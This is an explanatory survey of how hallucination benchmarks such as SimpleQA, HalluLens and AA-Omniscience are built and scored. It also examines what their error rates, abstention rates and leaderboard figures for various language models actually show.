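Human annotators wrote the SimpleQA questions, each of which needed a single answer that would not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not allowed, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct, so the annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second annotator then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because of ambiguous questions or conflicting sources.

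While writing a question, the annotator saw answers to it from four OpenAI models and graded each one. The annotator could continue with the question only if at least one answer was wrong, and otherwise had to write a new one. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in some easier questions.

This rule is looser than "questions GPT-4 can't answer", since three of the four models could have been right. It also favors questions that draw false answers, not just hard ones. If all four models had said "I don't know", the annotator would have had to drop the question. A low score on SimpleQA therefore does not mean that a model is usually wrong. The technology news site The Decoder (2024) missed this point and later corrected its report on the benchmark.

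A grader model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply that adds Virgil van Dijk "but I am not totally sure" is marked incorrect. SimpleQA's error rate therefore includes some hedged mistakes that Kim and colleagues would leave out, because they reserve "hallucination" for confident errors.

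### Whether other models failed the same questions

When SimpleQA launched, Wei and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic without search. The table shows six of them, with hallucination rates calculated by the AA-Omniscience formula, which divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get right.

| Model (2024) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
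| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% |

Wei and colleagues used the Claude scores to check whether they had just collected questions that are hard for GPT-4 in particular. If they had, Claude should have answered most of them correctly. It didn't, so they concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models in general.

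GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.1%, but these totals don't show whether the two models missed the same questions. Claude's mistakes could all be on questions that GPT-4o also got wrong, or they could all be among the 39.2% that GPT-4o did not get wrong. Only a question-by-question comparison could settle it.

The way SimpleQA was cleaned up provides some indirect evidence. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, balancing topics and correcting the answer key. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all three had got right.

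That step lowered the score of a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 58.4% to 55.6%. A drop that large implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered nearly all of the 73 questions correctly, so the questions that were easy for the other three models were also easy for it.

Models seem to have fewer of the hard questions in common. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new set than on the old one, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher and most other models' scores hardly changed. So selecting questions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed made the test harder for GPT-4o and the next generation of Claude, but not for models in general. This fits the finding from multiple-choice tests that models from the same developer share more errors. But the cleaning also changed the mix of topics and removed faulty questions, either of which could have shifted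 the scores.

### Closed-book scores since then

Haas and colleagues published closed-book results for 13 models on SimpleQA Verified. In February 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran four models on the original 4,326 SimpleQA questions for their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The rates of wrong answers and abstentions for those four models are calculated from rounded scores and could be off by a point or two.

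| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified, 2025 | 55% | 44% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | Verified, 2025 | 51% | 44% | 5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Verified, 2025 | 33% | 64% | 4% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Verified, 2025 | 19% | 16% | 65% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original, 2026 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | Original, 2026 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
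| Grok 4 | Original, 2026 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original, 2026 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A newer model can therefore answer many questions that GPT-4 got wrong. But Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, so when it didn't know the answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one.

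The ranking by accuracy also reflects both what a model knows and how willing it is to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's rose only from 49% to 50%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 4, so most of Claude's apparent deficit in knowledge came from its reluctance to guess.

For this reason, on 27 August 2026 the research group Epoch AI changed how it runs the test. Epoch AI's page on its own runs, *SimpleQA Verified*, reports that when given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI now tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should guess, which cut abstentions from an average of 15% to under 1%. It retired its earlier scores, so its figures from late 2026 are useful for comparing what models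 know but give almost no information about when they would abstain for an ordinary user. The figures can also overstate a model's knowledge if it saw the test questions in training, as Epoch AI suspects Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct did.

### The same questions with web search

None of these scores apply to an assistant that searches the web. Haas and colleagues report that models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they could use tools.

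A product built around search also did well. For the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi entered all 4,326 questions into Google and used its own AI model to check the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. Checking with a model adds some error. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% were right when the product ran on Gemini 2, and 91% after Google switched to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for.

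Some of the remaining errors had little to do with memory. When asked which river lies to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the AI Overview used a suitable tourism website but misread it and named the wrong river. When asked what year the Bob Marley Museum opened, it relied on pages that disagreed with one another. Questions like these could be risky with search even if the subject is well known, so a ranking of questions from closed-book tests may not hold for assistants that use search.

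### GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini

OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are still the clearest example of models that answer a similar share of questions correctly but differ in how often they give false answers. Of every 100 SimpleQA questions, o4-mini failed to answer 76 correctly and gave a false answer to 75 of those, a hallucination rate of 99%. gpt-5-thinking-mini failed to answer 78 correctly but gave a false answer to 26 of those, a rate of 33%. Even so, users had little reason to trust a specific answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini, because 26 of every 48 were wrong.

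Some of o4-mini's correct answers could be lucky guesses, so similar accuracy does not prove that the two models know similar amounts. Kalai and colleagues tested this by running both models again, once with the question alone and once with an instruction to guess.

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Bare question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
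| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Once both models guessed, they performed almost identically, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about 62 more questions in every 100, but it gained only about 6 more right answers, a success rate of 9% on the additional questions. Without the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. It had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which let it avoid many errors with little loss of accuracy.

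In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the larger gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and abstained on only 5%. It gave more than twice as many correct answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also more incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that abstaining at the right times can be easier for a small model. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can abstain on every question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must judge each answer. This resembles the problem with subjects a model has only partly learned. But o4-mini was also small and hardly ever abstained, so size alone can't explain the difference, and post-training is the more likely cause.

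### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues also put their argument about guessing into a formula. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess is worth $p-L(1-p)$ points on average, so it beats abstaining when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a benchmark has no penalty for wrong answers, a model maximizes its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, it should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% likely. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. Developers choose training methods and model versions partly by such scores, so they have a reason to prefer models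 that guess.

SimpleQA's creators had seen the problem. They proposed the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions attempted. For $C$ right and $W$ wrong answers to $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2C}{N+C+W}$$

One more guess, with probability $p$ of being right, adds an average of $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $p$ exceeds $F/2$. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38%, would gain from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for each wrong answer as an alternative. With a penalty of 9 points, every model they tested would have scored below zero.

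Models have some information they could use to decide when to abstain. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models each question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. Kalai and colleagues built a simple safeguard on this idea, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

The safeguard reduced the number of both wrong and right answers for all four models in the February runs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But its score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 43% to 52%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. When they stated it, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they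 tried, but at zero penalty they had changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but it does not show that training under new scoring rules would produce more careful models. Telling the models about the penalty was not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

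Incentives also can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions although accuracy-based benchmarks penalised them for it. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be, so a question without that instruction is closer to real use. They also note that the three grades have no category for an answer such as "I would guess", which could be more useful than a flat claim or a refusal.

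### What a wrong answer leaves unexplained

A low score on SimpleQA does not show which kinds of question a model gets wrong. One question asks on what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. Underwood is a famous singer, so this is probably a question about a rare detail of a familiar subject. Another asks which district of the Indian state of Sikkim has the transport-office code SK-06, and here the subject itself is obscure. Haas and colleagues describe the original questions as mostly niche, but the labels in SimpleQA Verified cover only topic, type of answer and whether the question needs reasoning or several steps, not how popular the subject is or whether a model recognises it.

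Other features of the questions could lower a score. About a third of the original questions, including 119 on when Colombian municipalities were founded, require a date, which a model can get wrong even when its answer is close. Some facts may have been missing from a model's training data. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because the publishers of their source pages had restricted how AI companies use those pages, and they note that the answers to niche questions may appear on very few websites.

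Researchers could add some of the missing labels by using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity, as Brzezinka did for Polish subjects. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the original questions. But page views would put the Underwood question among the popular ones, even though the requested detail is rare. To separate familiar-name questions from long-tail ones, researchers would need to measure both the subject's popularity and the detail's rarity.

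Google's researchers chose questions differently for FACTS Parametric, a closed-book set described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). They collected questions that reflect the interests of many users and that can all be answered from Wikipedia. Google DeepMind reports that the error rate on this set fell by 35% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The share of SimpleQA Verified questions without a right answer fell by a similar 39%, so the newer model's gains were not confined to subjects of wide interest. But the researchers kept only questions that were hard for models, so the error rate on FACTS Parametric can't be taken as the rate for popular subjects in general.

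## Obscure subjects and invented names in HalluLens

SimpleQA does not label obscure subjects. HalluLens, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, comes closer to testing them. It grades the Wikipedia pages behind its short questions by prominence, and it includes questions about things that do not exist, the extreme case of an obscure subject. Bang and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, with results for 13 models from 2024.

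### Rare facts in the training data

Earlier researchers had linked rarity to low accuracy. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, a database of simple facts. They measured a subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. For almost every type of fact, the ten models they tested were more accurate about popular subjects.

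Larger models did better overall, but mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model got 15% right, a 20-billion-parameter one got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. Some of those answers were probably guesses. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, even for unpopular subjects, because a name often hints at the country.

Page views measure what people read rather than what a model learned from. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and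 more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had lost many documents. The counts of relevant documents are rough, since only about 60% of the documents checked by hand contained relevant information.

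They also found that when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. A model trained on thousands of pages about a well-known person may therefore be no more accurate about a detail that hardly any of those pages mention than it would be for someone less known.

Both groups scored only accuracy, so they did not separate false answers from abstentions.

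### A lower limit on errors

The rule about birthdays that appear only once in the training data is a simplified version of a theorem by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose the training data contains $N$ examples, each a question with a reply. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once, and the singleton rate $s$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

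$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text.

The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If six out of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and the last two each give a different unknown person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the people appear only once.

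With 10 million examples and the same singleton rate, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 4.2. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must get at least 15.3% of questions wrong. With 100,000 examples, the third term is about 33 points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate.

The theorem builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations seen only once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the examples are singletons, about 20% of future questions should concern birthdays missing from the data. The model can only guess those, so its errors need not be about the singletons themselves.

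The theorem covers only facts that follow no pattern. When answers follow a pattern, as with countries in PopQA, a model can do better than the theorem's limit. The theorem also assumes that the training data has no errors and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in that data. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

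*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the theorem that leaves out questions and abstentions. Including them shows why the limit does not apply to a model that abstains. Suppose the training text always gives a birthday and never "I don't know". A model could repeat every birthday it has learned and abstain on the 20% of questions it can't answer. It would make no errors, but its replies would match the training text only 80% of the time. That makes $\delta$ about 20%, which cancels out the singleton rate.

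Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text. Post-training can increase $\delta$, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models without post-training.

### How HalluLens tests a model's memory

HalluLens has three closed-book tasks. (It also includes existing tests in which a model works from a supplied text, such as Vectara's.) For the first task, Bang and colleagues started with about 45,000 Wikipedia pages that carry a "good quality" mark. They graded the pages by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader can reach a page by following links:

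$$H(x)=\sum_{y\ne x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

In this formula, $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links between page $y$ and page $x$. A page scores highly if many others lead to it in a few clicks. Bang and colleagues use this score as a stand-in for how often the page's content appears in training data. They divided the pages into ten levels and drew 500 from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question about a random section of each page and then a short answer. Human checkers judged 97.2% of 250 sampled answers correct.

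The difficulty levels, like page views, do not reflect how rare the requested detail is. One sample question is who played the flute on George Harrison's song "Living in the Material World", which could count as easy because Harrison is famous. The subjects at the hardest level are also not very obscure. Bang and colleagues' example of a little-known topic, the extinct Madagascan rodent *Nesomys narindaensis*, is still better documented than a village postmaster.

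The second task consists of 250 requests for longer answers, such as a description of Cyclone Bejisa's effects on Réunion. Llama 3.1 405B splits each answer into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 76.8% of 500 claims. Bang and colleagues left out the five hardest levels because models might have declined too many of the requests, so this task provides little evidence about questions on obscure subjects.

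In the third task, the model is asked about something that does not exist. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names by recombining words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked them against the source databases. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products. Two models proposed names and a third combined them, because the results depended on which model invented the names. A web search then confirmed that the names were unused. A model "accepts" a name if it describes the thing as though it were real.

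Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation because a fixed set can end up in later models' training data, and those models could then score well by memorising it. In three runs with different questions, results for the short questions typically varied by about one percentage point or less.

### Wrong answers about real subjects

Bang and colleagues define "hallucination rate" as the share of answered questions that a model got wrong. The table gives that rate and the error rate, which is the share of all questions the model got wrong and can be calculated from the hallucination rate and the share of questions the model declined.

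| Model | Declined | Wrong, of questions answered | Error rate | Accepted recombined names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 18% | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% | 67% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 75% | 95% | 78% |
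| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 76% | 75% | 91% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 76% | 59% | 59% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19% | 68% | 55% | 61% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 73% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16% | 78% | 66% | 48% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 19% | 69% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 24% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 66% | 19% |

GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly, 53%, but gave wrong answers to 43%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest wrong answers because it declined most questions, and it answered only 9% correctly. Size alone does not determine this trade-off, as the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters show. The newer one, Llama 3.3, answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 30% for the older one, but its error rate was 40% rather than 18%.

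All 13 models gave fewer correct answers about less prominent pages. When they answered, most models were also wrong more often about obscure pages, but Llama 3.1 405B gave about the same share of wrong answers at every difficulty level. The Llama models also declined more questions at the hardest level. If Llama 3.1 405B answered fewer questions about obscure pages and got the same share of them wrong, its users were less likely to receive a false answer about an obscure page than about a prominent one.

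GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo rarely declined to answer at any difficulty level, so their error rates rose with obscurity, as Bielik's did on Polish subjects. The Claude models declined more often at the hardest level. But Claude 3 Sonnet was also wrong more often when it answered, which partly cancels out the effect of declining more.

An overall score hides such differences. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that existing evaluation methods obscure how models behave on rare subjects.

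Models with lower error rates on short questions usually accepted fewer invented names too, but they were not always more reliable in longer answers. In 66 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, the one with the lower error rate on short questions also accepted fewer invented names. It did better on longer answers in 56 of the 78. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest error rate on short questions but came tenth on longer answers. GPT-4o did best on longer answers, with 71% of its claims supported by Wikipedia, but came tenth on invented names.

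### Names that do not exist

Every model accepted recombined names more often than invented businesses, events and products. A likely reason is that a name made from parts of real species names resembles the names of the many species a model has barely learned about. Galeone and colleagues similarly found that a small Gemma model declined to answer fewer questions about plausible inventions than about obvious ones.

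The subject also made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted 22% of the invented medicines, 68% of the animals, 82% of the plants and 91% of the bacteria. Gemma 2 accepted no invented medicines, but only because it declined to discuss any medicine, real or not, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it could recognise an invented name.

When a model accepts an invented name as real, HalluLens counts a brief false description the same as a page of made-up details. One Claude model, for example, described the non-existent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then said that it could not confidently add anything else.

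Bang and colleagues also varied the supposed locations of the invented businesses and events, sorting cities and countries into three groups by how often their names appear in books. According to their appendix, models accepted the most inventions in the middle group, although a sentence in the main text reports the opposite. They suggest that models can detect that they lack information about rarely mentioned places, and have enough information about famous ones to detect that the business or event does not exist. This explanation fits the appendix and resembles the risk with subjects about which models have only partial information.

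*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) repeated the three tasks with new questions, using a Google model to write the questions and grade the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, the only model also in the table above, had almost the same results on short questions. It declined 19% and answered 87% of the rest incorrectly, compared with 14% and 85% in the original. It accepted 80% of the recombined names, more than the 64% in the original.

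Guo and Tan also compared models before and after post-training. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 94% of the invented names before and 80% after, but Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 73% to 96%. Post-training can therefore make a model more likely to accept an invented name, perhaps because it teaches the model to be helpful.

They were mainly interested in diffusion models, which fill in many words of a reply in parallel instead of writing from left to right. One of these, LLaDA2.0-mini, accepted 39% of the names, while the conventional model it was built from accepted 80%. Nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals contained the stock phrase "As of now, there is no". Guo and Tan say it is unclear whether the model was better at judging what it knew or had just learned to refuse more often.

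### One researcher's biography

The models in HalluLens are now old, and the ones Guo and Tan tested are small. In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026), a software researcher in Sweden, tested newer and larger models. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent them the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" through APIs and counted the false statements in each reply. He reports testing 29 models, but his table of results has 33 entries.

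Thirteen entries, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, have no false statements. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four and Grok 4 nine. The errors included a wrong birth year for the man in question, research awards he never won and an interest in photography. Most were precise, plausible details about someone the models could identify, so they look more like errors about a familiar name than about an unknown person.

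The test shows that several current models can write about a little-known researcher without inventing anything, but not how often they do so. Monperrus counted one reply per model, so a model that made something up in half of all biographies would have an even chance of passing. He also chose a subject with many publications, which most private individuals don't have.

The error counts aren't adjusted for length either. The model with the most errors wrote the longest reply, which was eight times as long as the shortest, and the shortest had no errors. One Qwen model avoided errors by replying that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, but that reply was useless as a biography. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors and the later Gemini 3 Pro made four, though with a single subject that difference could easily be chance.

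### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A much larger study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem with rare facts has changed since PopQA. It distinguishes facts that a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. It draws on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and more than 4 million replies from 13 models.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks. They counted it as known if the model met the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band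 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered without writing out their reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. The table compares facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth.

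| Gemini 3 Pro | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts known without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts known with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The model had stored nearly as many of the rare facts as the popular ones but was much worse at recalling them. Reasoning helped more with rare facts but did not close the gap. It recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models had missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that reasoning helps models find stored facts and not just work out the answers.

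Larger models leave fewer obscure facts unlearned, at least among facts in Wikipedia. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare questions. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for facts like these, although completing a passage is easier than answering a question without any context.

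Calderon and colleagues note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so their results may not apply to a local club or a private individual. Their work also can't show whether a model invents an answer when it fails to recall one. They told the models to reply with only a short answer and left abstentions out of the scores, so an assistant free to say "I don't know" might have abstained in many of the cases where recall failed.

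## What public leaderboards show

HalluLens tested models from 2024, and companies now replace their best models every few months. Public leaderboards are more current because their operators run the same test on each new release. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs one of these leaderboards, AA-Omniscience, which is the source of the hallucination-rate formula.

### How AA-Omniscience works

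The first version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields in which many people already use AI and need precise facts. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages.

An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then reworded or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, many cases could answer "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the system changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. As with SimpleQA, a low score therefore does not mean that a model is usually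 wrong. The errors also do not come mainly from recent events, since fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

The grader model is fairly lenient about hedging. Its instructions include an example question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet, but if a model replies that it doesn't know and that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as an abstention. SimpleQA's grader is stricter about hedged guesses, so error rates on the two tests aren't directly comparable.

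Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers, Artificial Analysis reports a net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. For $C$ right and $W$ wrong answers to $N$ questions,

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{C-W}{N}$$

A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or if it abstains on every question. Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth.

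In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed 600 questions that it had published and others that had become too easy. It also corrected some of the remaining questions, added new ones and changed the grader model. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

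### Reading the late-2026 scores

In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, but one company's "high" and another's "maximum" may not mean comparable amounts of reasoning.

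A hallucination rate of 50% does not mean that half of Claude Opus 5.5's answers are wrong. To find the error rate, we also need the accuracy:

$$\text{error rate}=\text{hallucination rate}\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

The accuracy, in turn, follows from the net score $S$ and the hallucination rate $H$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{S/100+H}{1+H}$$

On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' new *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 at maximum effort. Its hallucination rate is 50%, meaning it gave wrong answers to half the questions it didn't get right, so it was right on about 65% of all questions and wrong on about 17%. GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it would be wrong on 24% of questions if it were right on 60%, and on 18% if it were right on 70%.

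The table applies these formulas to other models. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and those for the other models on version 1 come from Jackson and colleagues. Rounding could put the calculated values off by a point or two. The last column excludes abstentions and partly correct answers.

| Model (effort, where stated) | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
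|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53% | 40% | 88% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 1.1 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |

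Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, but it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was more than three times as high, yet when it gave a specific answer, that answer was more likely to be right, because Gemini answered far more questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, is a more extreme case than Haiku. It later had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1, at 1%, according to the leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues. A model that small presumably gets such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

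A model with a high hallucination rate can also give few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.1 did not get 32% of the questions right, and it gave a wrong answer to 69% of those (its hallucination rate), so its error rate across all questions was 22%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same error rate with a hallucination rate of 26%. The two models took different versions of the test, but Fable 5.1 had also taken version 1, where its accuracy of 67% and net score of 43 imply an error rate of 24%.

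Hallucination rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers a different set of questions, which makes up 84% of the test for Haiku 4.5 and 32% for Fable 5.1. If a knowledgeable model has partial knowledge of a larger share of its set, a high rate could reflect harder decisions about whether to answer as well as a greater tendency to guess.

Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three models by net score, and the third-place model scored 46. Since Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It therefore failed to answer at least half the questions correctly, but it answered no more than about 4% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least ten more questions in every hundred correctly, and about 5% wrongly. Most users would probably prefer Carbon, although its hallucination rate is nearly three times as high.

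### How quickly the ranking changes

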